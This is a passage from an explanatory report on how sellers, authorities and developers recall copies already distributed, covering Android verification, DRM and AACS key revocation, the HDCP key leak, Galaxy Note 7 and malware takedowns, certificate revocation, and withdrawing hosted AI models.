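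The check took effect on 30 September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. It began with the app stores of Google, Samsung, Xiaomi, Oppo, Vivo, Honor and Transsion. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Android developer verification will reach every install source* that Google will start extending the check to all countries in January 2027, and to every source of apps, including sideloading, over the following months. Google says registered apps already account for more than 99% of Android installations worldwide.

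Open-source developers objected to the plan from early on, warning that it would effectively end sideloading. Google responded in November 2025 by promising experienced users a way around the check, as Jacobs reported in *Android won't kill sideloading after all*. Google calls this the advanced flow. Users turn on Android's developer settings, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours. After proving their identity again, they can allow unregistered apps for seven days or indefinitely.

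Google added the restart to cut off a scammer who is on a call with the victim or controlling the phone remotely, and the day's wait to give the victim time to reconsider, according to Business Standard's *Google kicks off Android developer verification process, shares timeline*. Developers can still install an unregistered app from a computer with adb, a standard Android programming tool.

Google also made a concession to hobbyists, who can share apps with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing an identity document. The limit was 20 when Google first described hobbyist accounts. Critics still worry that even the softened rules could stifle independent software. Ars Technica, quoted in Slashdot's *Google Will Launch Android App Verification Requirement Globally In January 2027* (2026), described Google as "forging ahead" despite numerous objections.

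Google's main argument for developer verification is that malware is over 90 times more common in sideloaded apps than in apps from its store, according to its own analysis (reported in Android Authority's *Android's new developer verification rollout begins, sideloading changes are next*, 2026). Google attributes this largely to anonymity. A developer who has to prove their identity will probably find it harder to return under a new name after a ban. But Google also reviews the apps in its store, while verification only establishes who made an app, so the difference in malware rates doesn't show how much verification alone would achieve.

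The 99% figure counts installations, so popular apps dominate it and a specialist tool with a few hundred users hardly affects it. The remaining 1% matters disproportionately for recalls, because a developer who expects Google to act against an app has the most reason not to register it.

Verification does little about copies that people already have. *Google's new Android sideloading rules are live* (Siddiqui, 2026) relays a Reddit user's account that unregistered apps installed before the check arrived keep working and that Google doesn't delete them, although users can update them only through the advanced flow or adb. Google describes the check as applying when apps are installed or updated, not when they are opened. Withdrawing a developer's registration would presumably be like delisting their apps from every source at once, and Google would still need Play Protect to disable or remove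 installed copies.

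## How DRM systems revoke keys and licenses

Apple and Google can stop an app because they control much of the phone that runs it. A company that sells films or e-books usually has less control over the device, so it relies on DRM and controls the key that decrypts the file.

To recall a DRM-protected file, the seller has to withdraw the key after the sale. If the customer's player goes online, a server can grant permission for a limited time and then refuse to renew it. Many disc players never go online, so the system that protects Blu-ray and HD DVD films uses data on the discs to block players. The two designs differ in how they can affect copies customers already have.

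### Licenses from a server

When a customer first opens a protected file, the player (a device or a program) contacts the seller's license server and sends the customer's account, the device's identity and the title. The server checks that the customer has paid and replies with a license, which contains the decryption key in a form that only this device can use. The license also sets conditions, such as an expiry date, and the player decrypts the file only while those conditions are met.

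A seller has little power to revoke a license that never expires. The server can refuse later license requests, for example from a customer's new tablet, but a player that already has its license keeps working. Similarly, the delisting of TikTok left the app on phones that already had it.

With a license lease, the player has to renew the license from a server before it expires. If the server rejects the request, or the player can't reach it, the file stops opening once the license expires. Apple's periodic check on in-house apps works on the same principle, and a developer could also lease an AI model that runs on a customer's machine.

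The length of the lease determines how fast a recall works. Suppose leases last L days, players renew them only on the last day, and renewal dates are spread evenly. If the seller stops renewing, the share of copies still working after t days is 1 − t/L. With 30-day leases, two-thirds of the copies still work after ten days and none after thirty. In the formula for surviving copies, m (the share that misses the recall) therefore reaches zero on a known date. This assumes users can't set the clock back, so the player needs a time source its owner doesn't control.

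Shorter leases speed up a recall, but they make honest customers more dependent on the server. With a one-day lease, a customer could lose access to a book during a long flight, and a two-day server outage would lock out everyone.

Microsoft closed its e-book store in 2019 and recalled the books from customers that July. It announced in a customer notice, *The books category is closing* (2019), that it had stopped selling, renting and taking orders for e-books on 2 April. Customers could keep reading their books in Edge, Microsoft's web browser, until early July, when Microsoft would remove them and refund the full purchase price. Free books would also be removed, while rented books would remain available until the end of the rental period.

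Microsoft offered an additional $25 credit to customers who had written notes in their books before 2 April. Amazon had offered $30 or a replacement copy after it deleted *1984*, but only once customers had sued. Microsoft also gave three months' warning. Thurrott's *Microsoft Ebook Refunds Coming in July* (2019) quotes a follow-up email telling buyers they would lose access when Microsoft processed the refunds.

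Microsoft did not explain in its notice how it would stop the books from opening. It may have deleted the files, withdrawn the licenses or done both. It recalled the books because it no longer wanted to run the shop, not because anything was wrong with them or a rights holder had complained. A seller that leases its files has to run a license server for as long as customers use them, so when it leaves the business, it recalls everything it has sold.

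### One disc for every player except the revoked ones

A film studio that sells discs can't rely on a license server, because every copy of a disc is identical and a player may never connect to a network. If someone extracts the keys from one player and publishes them, the studio wants its next disc to play in all the other players but be impossible to decrypt with the published keys.

Cryptographers call this problem broadcast encryption, because everybody receives the same message but only chosen recipients should be able to read it. *Revocation and Tracing Schemes for Stateless Receivers* (Naor, Naor and Lotspiech, 2001) describes the method later used for high-definition discs. A stateless receiver is a player that can't retain information from past messages, so it has only the keys installed at the factory and the data on the current disc.

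In one DRM scheme, a film disc has two parts. The body is the film, encrypted with a key chosen for that disc. The header contains several encrypted copies of the disc's key, each of which a different group of players can unlock. A player finds the header entry for a group it belongs to, unlocks the disc's key with that group's key, and plays the film. To shut out a player, the authority that issues the keys leaves that player out of every group in the header.

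The hard part is choosing the groups. If each player had only its own key, the header would need an entry for every player still allowed. For a billion players, at 16 bytes an entry, that is about 16 gigabytes, more than half of a 25-gigabyte Blu-ray disc. If every possible group had its own key instead, one entry would always be enough, but each player would have to store a key for every group it belonged to. With only eight players, that is 128 keys each, and the number doubles with every player added.

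Naor and colleagues' simpler method, called complete subtree, pairs up players, then pairs up the resulting groups until one group contains everyone. Eight players, for example, form four pairs (1–2, 3–4, 5–6 and 7–8), two groups of four (1–4 and 5–8) and one group of eight. Counting each single player as a group too, there are fifteen groups, and each has its own key. A player stores the keys of the four groups it belongs to: itself, its pair, its group of four and the group of eight. If the authority has revoked no players, the header needs only one entry, made with the key for all eight.

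Now suppose that someone publishes the keys of player 3. The authority can no longer use any of the four keys that player 3 holds. It looks for the largest groups that don't contain player 3 and finds three:

- player 4 on its own;
- the pair 1–2;
- the four players 5–8.

Together these cover the other seven players. Player 6 unlocks the disc with the key for 5–8, which it has had since it left the factory. Player 3 can't use any of the entries.

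With N players and r of them revoked, the header needs at most r × log₂(N/r) entries, where log₂ of a number is how many times it can be halved before reaching 1. For one revoked player out of eight, the maximum is log₂ 8, or three, as in the example. If the authority also revokes player 6, the header needs four entries, one each for player 4, player 5, the pair 1–2 and the pair 7–8. The maximum is then 2 × log₂ 4, which is also four.

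### The subset-difference method

The second method needs a shorter header because it defines groups by whom they leave out. Each group is one branch of the tree minus a smaller branch inside it. To revoke player 3, the authority uses a single group, "all eight except 3". To revoke 3 and 6, it needs two, "1–4 except 3" and "5–8 except 6". Naor and colleagues call the method subset difference and state that it never takes more than 2r − 1 entries to revoke r players. The maximum for two players is therefore three. Revoking 1 and 3 takes that many, with one entry for players 5–8, one for player 2 and one for player 4.

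In a system of about a billion players, each player would now belong to more than four billion groups, far too many to store a key for each. The method therefore lets players calculate most keys when they need them. It uses a one-way function, which is easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. From a secret value for one point in the tree, a player can calculate the values for all the points below it, but not for the points above.

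The factory gives player 3 values for the branches that split off from the path leading to it. In the tree of all eight players, these are the branches 5–8, 1–2 and 4. Player 3 can calculate every value below those points, but none on its own path. It therefore can't calculate the key for "all eight except 3", although every other player can.

The size of the tree determines how many values each player stores. Player 3 stores seven: three for the tree of eight, two for its branch of four, one for its pair, and one for discs that revoke nobody. In a system of N players, each stores ½(log₂N)² + ½log₂N + 1 values. The first term dominates in large systems, so people often give the storage as about ½(log₂N)² keys.

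The table compares the two methods. Its last row uses 2³⁰ players, which is about 1.07 billion.

| Players and revocations | Complete subtree: entries in the header | Complete subtree: keys in each player | Subset difference: entries in the header | Subset difference: keys in each player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 players, 1 revoked | 3 | 4 | 1 | 7 |
| 8 players, 2 revoked | at most 4 | 4 | at most 3 | 7 |
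| 2³⁰ players, 1,000 revoked | at most about 20,000 | 31 | at most 1,999 | 466 |

If each entry holds 16 bytes of encrypted key data, the header in the last row is about 320 kilobytes for complete subtree and 32 kilobytes for subset difference. But subset difference requires each player to store 466 keys instead of 31, which is still very little memory.

DVD-Audio, a music disc format, reserved 3 megabytes for its header. Naor and colleagues calculated that the format's existing scheme could revoke about 10,000 players in that space. Subset difference could revoke up to 250,000, partly because it could revoke whole branches at once, such as all the players from one manufacturer.

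With both methods, owners of revoked players can't unlock a disc that excludes those players, even if they all pool their keys. This is a mathematical guarantee, but it holds only if the encryption is sound and the remaining players' keys stay secret.

### How AACS uses the method

The Advanced Access Content System, or AACS, protects films on Blu-ray and on HD DVD, a rival format sold in 2007. Its licensing body, AACS LA, issues keys to manufacturers and decides which to revoke. According to the system's specification, AACS LA's *Advanced Access Content System* (2019), AACS uses the subset-difference method and needs an average of 1.28 entries per revoked player. Naor and colleagues had found 1.25 in simulations. AACS LA raises the header's version number each time it changes the list of revoked players.

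A player can't ignore this kind of revocation, because it needs the header to get the disc's key. If the player's own keys no longer work with the header, it can't decrypt the film. This works without sending the player an instruction, and its owner gains nothing by modifying the software to ignore the header.

AACS LA can give every player its own keys or let several share a set, but revoking a shared set affects every player that uses it. In 2007 the most exposed players were PC programs such as WinDVD and PowerDVD, and revoking one program's keys affected everyone who used it. Jon Healey of the *Los Angeles Times*, whom EFF quoted, called the process a "blunt instrument" because it affected users whether or not they had copied any films.

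### The test in 2007

By mid-December 2006, people had found ways to unlock individual AACS discs. In late February 2007, the first keys taken from a player appeared on the internet. The keys analysts had extracted from software players were enough to decrypt every disc sold up to then, according to *Software HD-DVD/Blu-ray Players Updated* (2007), an article from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy.

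AACS LA could have revoked the keys on the next discs pressed, but customers who had paid for WinDVD would have been unable to play those discs. In April it announced that it was expiring the affected programs' keys and that users could get new ones through an online update. AACS LA explained that this let manufacturers update their customers' programs before discs with the new header went on sale. Revocation worked without an internet connection, but honest users needed one to update their players and play the new discs.

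Corel, the publisher of WinDVD, told its customers that they had to install the free update. Michael Ayers, the chairman of the AACS business group, said that AACS LA could respond to future attacks the same way, by replacing the compromised keys (*DVD Security Group Says It Fixed Flaws*, Redmond Channel Partner, 2007). Stand-alone players kept working because nobody had found problems with their security.

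The discs that revoked the leaked keys were due in shops on 22 May, about three months after the first player key leaked. Princeton CITP's *AACS Updated, Broken Again* (2007) attributes part of the delay to AACS LA's contracts, which required it to give manufacturers 90 days' notice before revoking their keys. The software companies also needed time to restructure their programs, since otherwise the attackers could have extracted the new keys the same way.

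Customers who obtained the discs a few days early confirmed that the old keys no longer worked, so the revocation had succeeded, as Naor and colleagues' mathematics implied it would. But on 17 May, five days before the official release, the Antiguan company SlySoft updated its copying program to handle the new discs. The company had apparently extracted keys from a different player and kept them secret until AACS LA had revoked all the others. By 30 May, members of the web forum Doom9 had published another working key, as Boing Boing's *New AACS processing key leaks onto the net* (2007) reported.

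Princeton CITP had guessed in April that attackers would need about three weeks to extract keys from the updated software. SlySoft's success doesn't test that guess, because its keys came from another player. Its success was worse for AACS LA than a quick extraction would have been, because the new discs were vulnerable before they officially went on sale.

AACS LA could at least find out which player SlySoft had broken. Naor and colleagues had included a tracing method for this, which works without taking the pirate program apart. The authority prepares test headers that only some players can unlock and checks whether the program can still decrypt the content. If each test halved the number of suspects, about thirty tests would single out one player in a billion. But once AACS LA knew which player to revoke, it would have to give another 90 days' notice.

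Attackers therefore had a lasting advantage in speed. If they take a days to publish a working key after each new header appears, and the authority then takes d days to replace the header, new releases are safe for a share a/(a + d) of the time. With three weeks for the attackers and 90 days for the authority, the share is 21/111, or about 19%. In May 2007 a was zero, so the share was also zero. Shorter contracts would have had limited benefit, because pressing and shipping discs takes several weeks, and attackers can keep keys from several players in reserve.

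Even the safe periods only delayed copying, because each newly extracted key opened all the discs already on sale, including those released while the system was secure. A short delay can still be valuable to a studio that sells many copies in a film's first weeks. Princeton CITP's *AACS* (2007) described the contest that January as a game in which the authority tries to maximize the revenue that the protection adds. By April, Princeton CITP had concluded that the authority would do nearly as well by no longer revoking keys if attackers needed only a few weeks for each round.

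### The attempt to erase a published key

Before the updated discs arrived, AACS LA also tried to get one of the leaked keys off the web. The key was only sixteen bytes long and had been on a few sites for months. In late April and early May 2007, AACS LA sent letters demanding that sites take it down. Ayers told the Los Angeles Times (2007) that the group wanted to prevent more films from being copied while it waited for the exploitable programs to be disabled, and to show that it would not stand by while people attacked its system.

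Digg, a site where users submitted and voted on news stories, complied and removed stories that contained the key. Its users revolted, and the administrators gave in, according to *Has Digg Dug a Legal Hole for Itself?* (2007). Thousands of people responded to the letters by posting the key on their own sites. Boing Boing, a blog hostile to AACS, wrote that more than a million pages had published the key within days.

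Princeton CITP's *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (2007) describes the effort to suppress the extracted sixteen-byte key as hard to understand. The studios' real aim was to stop people from sharing films, which are huge files and cumbersome to pass around. Any tactic that could suppress the key should work even better against films, but the studios had not managed to suppress those.

The letters probably did limited damage. *In Web Uproar, DVD Antipiracy Code Spreads Wildly* (2007), a newspaper report in The Tech, noted that using the key took technical skill and specialized software, so its wider circulation might not seriously threaten the studios. People with that skill had presumably already found the key.

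Revocation worked better than the letters because it did not require AACS LA to find anyone who had the key. Copies of the published number were stored on computers that AACS LA had no connection to. The new header made those copies useless for the discs released on 22 May without deleting them, but they remained useful for every disc sold before then.

### Why revocation doesn't reach discs already sold

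AACS LA can't change the header of a disc after the factory has pressed it. A disc from January 2007, whether sold or still in a warehouse or shop, contains entries that the leaked keys can unlock. A studio can press the same film again with a new header, but this doesn't help much when people can decrypt the old edition and share the result.

AACS can affect older discs in one way. When a PC plays a film, the disc drive first checks whether the player program is on a list of revoked programs. New discs carry updated lists, and AACS LA requires the drive to keep the newest one it has read. After a customer inserts a new disc, the drive can therefore reject a revoked program even when an older disc is in the tray. This may be why Corel, according to Digital Trends, warned that customers who did not update WinDVD would be unable to play the discs they already owned.

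That is a kind of recall, but it disables the customer's program and leaves the disc intact, so the same disc still plays in another player or after the program is updated. A drive receives the revocation list only when it reads a newer disc.

In the formula, a new header leaves m at 100% for every disc already sold, so R equals N, as with delisting. AACS revocation stops a player from playing future films without taking back any film from a customer.

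### The leak of the HDCP master key

AACS LA could keep revoking players one after another, but the authority behind High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP) lost that ability in September 2010. Intel developed HDCP to protect video sent by cable from a disc player to a television. It encrypts the signal so that nobody can record it from the cable, and it lets each device check that the other has a license.

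HDCP depended on a single master key, which the authority used to calculate each device's private key from its public key. When two devices were connected, each combined its private key with the other's public key. The authority's calculation ensured that both devices arrived at the same secret number, which they used to encrypt the film. A device with an invented private key would have arrived at a different number, and the connection would have failed.

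Reports that someone had posted the HDCP master key online appeared on 14 September, and Intel confirmed two days later that the key was genuine, according to Silicon UK's *Intel Admits Theft Of Copy Protection Protocol*. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that anyone with the master key could calculate valid private keys, so unlicensed devices could pass as licensed ones. An eavesdropper on the cable could also work out both devices' private keys and decrypt the film.

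CDRinfo's *HDCP 'Master Key' Leaked Online* (2010) lists key revocation as one of HDCP's three stages of protection. Revocation was meant for cases where the keys of a few devices had been compromised. After the master key leaked, the maker of an unlicensed device could replace a revoked key with a new one at almost no cost. The maker could presumably also copy the keys of a popular television, so that the authority could not revoke the counterfeit without cutting off the owners of the genuine sets.

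Princeton CITP points out that Crosby and colleagues had explained in 2001 how to reconstruct the master key from a modest number of device keys, so the leak should not have been a complete surprise. HDCP's private keys were mathematically related, and each one that attackers extracted brought them closer to the master key. AACS's subset-difference method avoids this weakness. Keys extracted from AACS players open the discs those players could open, but they don't let anyone calculate the keys of all the other players.

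Intel still expected HDCP to remain effective. It cited the many licensed devices in use and, as TechSpot reported, legal remedies against anyone who sold a device based on the leaked key. The main remedy was the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, an American law that restricts tools for getting around copy protection. Princeton CITP also expected consumers to notice little, because it thought HDCP had always served more to shape the electronics market than to secure films, and it expected established manufacturers to keep buying licenses.

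### Decrypted copies

Of the designs described here, only the online lease lets a seller truly recall files it has already handed out. Suppose a studio has sold a film to a million people on disc and to another million as a download with a 30-day lease. If the studio stops renewing the leases, every download that still depends on its license will stop working within 30 days. If it instead has AACS LA revoke every player, the discs will still play in those players, except on PCs whose drives have received a newer list.

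Neither design can revoke a decrypted copy. A player has to decrypt a film to show it, and software that captures the result can save it as an ordinary video file. That file has no header to check and no license to renew, so any video program can play it. If ten of the million download customers have made such copies, their copies will still play after the leases end. Likewise, if a Microsoft customer had saved an unprotected copy of a book before July 2019, that copy would have remained readable.

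Naor and colleagues treat the sharing of decrypted content as a separate problem. Their method controls who can decrypt a disc, and their tracing method finds the source of leaked keys. They refer to other research on tracing people who share decrypted content, which might use marks hidden in the film itself. A studio that found a leaker this way could revoke the leaker's player or stop renewing their licenses, but neither step would affect the file they had already shared.

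## How many copies a remote recall reaches

Amazon did not publish how many devices carried out its command to delete *1984*, and Google did not publish how many carried out its command to remove DroidDream. Better figures exist for a phone model that caught fire and for two pieces of malware that police deleted through the criminals' servers. Researchers have also measured how web browsers behave after an authority revokes a website's certificate.

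### The Galaxy Note 7

Samsung sold roughly 3.06 million Galaxy Note 7 phones in 2016. After some of their batteries caught fire, it offered exchanges in September. Some of the replacements caught fire too, so Samsung recalled every unit and discontinued the model.

Owners returned most of the recalled Galaxy Note 7s before Samsung disabled any. By 27 September the company had recovered 60% of the recalled phones in South Korea and the United States, according to Fortune's *Samsung Says It Has 60% of Recalled Galaxy Note 7 Phones* (2016). Weiss (2016), in *Samsung*, put the share at about 85% on 7 November, when the company was releasing an update that capped battery charging at 60%. On 9 December Samsung said that more than 93% of American units had been returned. It announced a second update that would stop the remaining American phones from charging at all, starting on 19 December and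 reaching them within 30 days.

Returns were slower in some other countries. Farooqui (2016), in *Over 2.7 million Galaxy Note 7 devices returned*, gives a worldwide count equivalent to about 88% in mid-December, with South Korea behind North America and Europe. PhoneArena's *Over 96% of recalled Galaxy Note 7 units have been returned* gives the highest figure, about five months after the recall began. Because of that figure, the US Department of Transportation stopped requiring airlines to warn passengers about the phone before boarding.

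If the 96% refers to American phones, as the airline decision suggests, the share still outstanding fell from 7% to 4% around the time of the second update. Some of those owners might have taken the refund anyway, so the update accounts for at most three percentage points.

These figures also don't measure how many phones the update disabled. A phone that its owner kept but could no longer charge counts as unreturned, although it is probably no longer much of a fire risk. Rash (2016) wrote in *Samsung to Send Out Note7 Software Update to Totally Disable Charging* that Samsung wanted the phones back "regardless of the wishes of the phone's owners". An owner who wanted to keep one could presumably have avoided the update by keeping the phone offline.

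Samsung also depended on mobile carriers to deliver the update. Verizon, the largest in the United States, said on 9 December that it would not take part because it was worried about customers who had no other phone to switch to, according to Fortune (2016). Disabling a dangerous device can also endanger an owner who needs it to call for help.

Even so, the Note 7 recall did far better than most. At a 2017 workshop, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission estimated that consumers return or repair only about 6% of the recalled goods they have bought. Many buyers of a cheap toaster never hear about the recall, or don't think the refund is worth the trouble. Samsung could send warnings to the phones, and it offered a refund on a device that cost hundreds of dollars. Its connection to the phones probably helped more by letting it warn owners than by letting it disable the hardware.

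### Emotet

Police can sometimes recall malware because its makers have built a tether into it. Emotet joined each computer it infected to a botnet, a network of machines that criminals control remotely. According to the FBI's *Application for a Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2021), an infected computer tried to contact the criminals' servers about every fifteen minutes. The criminals could then send it a newer version of Emotet or other malware, such as ransomware.

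In January 2021, police in several countries took over some of these servers. Around 26 January, foreign officers working with the FBI replaced the Emotet file on a server with one of their own, and infected computers downloaded it as a routine update. The new file replaced the malware's encryption keys and its list of servers, so the computers began contacting the police instead of the criminals.

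The file also contained an uninstaller set for 25 April. Hasherezade and Segura (2021) explain that early reports gave the date as 25 March because the code counts months from zero. They suggest that the delay gave system administrators time to look for other infections. German federal police also wanted to identify victims and collect evidence. On the set date, the uninstaller removed Emotet from each computer that already had the file. It relied on the computer's own clock and needed no further command, much like an expiring license lease.

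Estimates of how many Emotet-infected computers the police reached differ by a factor of twenty. SecurityWeek's *Uninstall Command Completes Emotet Botnet Cleanup Operation* reports that police served the uninstall update to roughly one million. The German police counted just over 50,000 systems redirected to their servers, according to SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police*. The German figure is a more credible measure of coverage because it counts machines that contacted the servers, while the million matches SecurityWeek's estimate of the size of the whole botnet.

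Investigators had identified about 1.6 million infected computers by their internet addresses, so 50,000 would be only 3% of them. But that count covers almost ten months, and owners had presumably cleaned or replaced many of those computers before the police acted. Counting by internet address is also inaccurate, since one computer can have several addresses over time and many computers in an office can share one.

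The American figures have the same problem on a smaller scale. The FBI listed more than 45,000 computers in the United States that appeared to be infected, but only about 2,000 had received the police file by 19 February. To receive it, a computer had to be switched on and contact a server where police had replaced the file. Infected computers tried to do this every fifteen minutes, so those that were switched on should have received the file within three weeks. Many of the others were probably switched off or no longer infected.

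The police uninstaller also disabled Emotet rather than fully removing it. It deleted the settings that started Emotet, then tried and failed to move the program file, according to a Malwarebytes analysis quoted by SearchSecurity. WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021) adds that the uninstaller did not remove other malware that had arrived through the botnet.

Emotet was back by 14 November 2021. Black Lotus Labs' *Emotet Redux* (2022) counted about 130,000 infected machines in 179 countries over the following months. These were probably new infections rather than survivors of the clean-up, since the new version used a different encryption scheme and had some initial help from another botnet, TrickBot. The police had cleaned up copies on victims' computers, but the operators could still make and distribute more.

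### PlugX and the infected USB drives

PlugX is a family of malware that lets an attacker search a Windows computer and steal its files. One variant, which the FBI attributes to a group of hackers paid by the Chinese government, also spreads by USB drive. It hides the files on the drive and shows a disguised shortcut. When the user opens the shortcut, the malware installs itself on the computer and then infects other drives plugged into it.

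Every copy of this variant contacts the same internet address for instructions. In September 2023, researchers at the French security company Sekoia took over the address, which was no longer in use, for $7. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports that 2.5 million internet addresses connected to it over the next six months, with 90,000 to 100,000 connecting on a typical day.

The hackers had included a command that makes PlugX delete itself, without requiring a signature that only they could make. Anyone who controlled the address could therefore send it. Each computer needed only one reply from the server to be cleaned, and the same reply worked on all of them. Another criminal could have used the same weakness to take over the botnet for $7.

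Police in France and the FBI used the command with Sekoia's help. According to the FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, the server first requested an infected machine's internet address and sent the deletion command only if the machine was in the United States. PlugX then deleted its files and the settings that started it with Windows, stopped running, and used a temporary script to remove what was left.

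The American operation cleaned about 4,258 computers and networks between 28 August 2024 and 3 January 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*. At least 45,000 American internet addresses had contacted the server since September 2023, so coverage would be about 9%, though counting addresses raises the same doubts here as it does for Emotet.

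The command could reach only computers that contacted the server. PlugX can also exist on air-gapped networks, which have no internet connection, and this variant was designed to carry files out of them on USB drives. Sekoia, quoted by Security Affairs, called such infections "beyond our reach".

A USB drive has no internet connection, so it can receive a command only through a computer. The deletion command cleaned the computer but left PlugX on any drive plugged into it. Aimé and Meslay therefore wrote a small program that would also clean the drive and restore the user's hidden files. To install it, the server had to send six replies instead of one. They called this method "very intrusive" because it rearranged and deleted files on people's drives. It still missed every drive that wasn't plugged in at the time. The international campaign mostly used the simpler deletion command.

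A missed drive can undo the recall, because plugging it into a cleaned computer may infect that computer again. In mid-December 2024, more than three months into the operation, the FBI reported that it was still disinfecting machines at a consistent rate. Computers in daily use should have received the command in the first few days, so the later ones had probably been offline for a long time or had caught PlugX more recently. Figures from the ten countries in the international campaign are also consistent with reinfection. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, Sekoia's server sent 59,475 clean-up commands to 5,539 internet addresses. That is about eleven per address, although several computers sharing one address could also explain it.

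Suppose that infected drives spread PlugX to 30 computers a day and each computer receives the deletion command two days later. About 60 computers will be infected at any time, however long the police keep sending the command. When they stop, the number will start to grow. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way PlugX spreads makes it "nearly unstoppable".

### Web certificates

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, much as a developer does to an iPhone. If someone steals the website's private key, the issuing authority can revoke the certificate. But the thief can still impersonate the site to any browser that hasn't received the revocation.

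Traditionally, a browser either downloaded the certificate authority's list of revoked certificates or asked the authority's server about the certificate it was checking. Both methods need a connection to the authority, and most browsers accepted the certificate if the check couldn't be completed, which engineers call soft-fail. Rejecting the certificate instead, called hard-fail, would have made thousands of websites unreachable whenever an authority's server went down.

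Soft-fail works against accidents but not against attackers. To impersonate a bank, a thief with the bank's key usually has to control the victim's network connection, perhaps through a café's Wi-Fi. That control also lets the thief block the browser's request to the authority, and the browser will then accept the stolen certificate. Apple's check on in-house iPhone apps is safer against such blocking, because an app that the phone can't verify eventually stops working.

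Liu, Tome and colleagues (2015), in *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI*, tested 30 combinations of browser and operating system and found that none of the mobile browsers they tested checked whether a certificate had been revoked. Chrome came with a list of revoked certificates that Google updated remotely and an attacker could not easily block, but the list covered only 0.35% of all revocations. Google had deliberately kept it short and concentrated on the most serious cases.

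Browser makers have since improved their lists, and the industry is shortening the life of certificates. Since March 2026 a new public website certificate can last at most 200 days, and the limit will fall to 47 days in 2029. Like a license lease, a revoked certificate stops working when it expires, even in a browser that never received the revocation.

### The recalls compared

The table lists these cases with the two earlier ones. The percentages for Emotet and PlugX are rough lower estimates, because the totals count internet addresses and include machines that were probably no longer infected.

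| Recall | Channel | Copies targeted | Share reached | Time taken | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *1984*, 2009 | Kindle's cellular link | Under 2,000 Kindles | Not published | At least four days | Possibly offline Kindles and files saved on computers |
| DroidDream, 2011 | Google's open connection to Android phones | About 260,000 phones | Not published | Days | Stolen data and the flaws that let the malware in |
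| Galaxy Note 7, 2016–17 | Refunds, plus updates sent through carriers | 3.06 million phones | 88% returned by mid-December; later over 96%, perhaps in the US only | About five months | Phones that owners kept, some of them disabled |
| Emotet, 2021 | The criminals' update servers, under police control | Up to 1.6 million computers | Over 50,000 computers, or about 3% | Three months | Inactive files, other malware and operators able to rebuild |
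| PlugX in the US, 2024–25 | The hackers' abandoned internet address | At least 45,000 internet addresses | About 4,258 computers and networks, or 9% | Four months | USB drives and offline computers |
| Web certificates, tested in 2015 | The browser's own check or list | All revoked certificates | None on mobile browsers; 0.35% on Chrome's list | Until the certificate expired | Revoked certificates that browsers still accepted |

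The Note 7 is the easiest case for the formula R = N[e + (1 − e)m]. Nobody can copy a phone, so e is zero. N was 3.06 million and m, the share not yet returned in mid-December, was 11.8%, so R was about 360,000 phones. If returns later reached 96% worldwide as well, R fell to about 122,000.

PlugX fits the formula less well because its copies multiply during the recall. An infected USB drive is in effect an outside copy, since it works without the server and can make more copies that do the same.

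### When 97% is enough

Suppose a recall reaches 97% of 3.06 million phones and leaves 91,800 in use. If each phone has a one-in-10,000 chance of catching fire within a year (an invented figure), the recall cuts the expected number of fires from 306 to about nine. One phone's fire doesn't make another phone more dangerous, so the recall removes 97% of the harm. Recovering more phones is still worthwhile, but each additional one makes only a small difference.

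Now suppose the same recall concerns a file, and each remaining holder has a one-in-10,000 chance of posting a usable copy online within a year. The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^91,800, or about 99.99%. After that, anyone can download the file, so the vendor's deletion of 97% of the copies no longer matters much. To bring the chance of a leak down to 10%, the vendor would have to delete about 99.97% of all copies, leaving no more than about 1,050. This also assumes nobody posted the file before the recall began.

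Recalling the file would still delay the first leak. At these rates, it would come after about a day on average if all 3.06 million copies stayed in use, and after about 40 days if only 91,800 did. That might be enough time to fix a flaw that the file reveals, or to sell most of the tickets to a film. But if the contents stay dangerous for years, the recall would only postpone the harm.

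## Withdrawing an AI model that runs on its developer's servers

A developer that serves its AI model only through an endpoint avoids the problem of missed copies, because it has never handed out the weights. The developer can withdraw the model by no longer answering requests.

In June 2026 the American company Anthropic withdrew its two newest models a few hours after receiving a government order. It brought them back less than three weeks later.

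### How a hosted model disappears

Each request to a hosted model includes the customer's key, which works like a password, and the name of the model the customer wants. Software at the endpoint checks the key and passes the request to machines that have that model's weights in memory. To withdraw the model, the developer changes the rule that connects the name to the machines. A request for the model then produces an error message or goes to another model.

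The developer can withdraw access to the model without changing or deleting its weights. The weights stay in the developer's storage, and the machines that were running the model can load a different one. The developer can reverse the withdrawal by restoring the access rule.

Access through an endpoint resembles a license lease that lasts for a single request. After the developer withdraws the model, it at most finishes the answers it has already begun. An AI agent (a program that uses a model to do a long task through a series of requests) fails at its next request, even if the task is half done.

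Developers also sell access through partners. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google Cloud and Microsoft's Foundry offer models from other developers, and GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant, lets users choose among models. These partners deal with their customers directly, so each has to cut off its own customers' access to a withdrawn model. The customers may not know which model their software uses. After Anthropic's withdrawal, the National Law Review legal note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* recommended that companies check their software for aliases, which are names that can point to different models over time, and for rules that switch models automatically.

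### Measures short of a shutdown

A developer that controls the endpoint can also restrict a model without withdrawing it. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sorts the options into five groups. Its advice is limited to models that customers reach through an interface, because the restrictions are largely unenforceable once a model is open source. The last column of the table is partly inference.

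| Group | Examples | What the developer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block particular people or groups, or admit only those on an approved list | Knowledge of who the users are |
| Limit frequency | Cap the prompts per hour, the number of users or the number of applications built on the model | A count of requests and accounts |
| Restrict abilities or features | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can consider at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it, limit how far it can act on its own | Filters, or time to retrain the model |
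| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, offer narrower versions, cut off web browsing and other tools | Knowledge of what customers do with the model |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market, cut the power to its machines, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review | Control over every endpoint |

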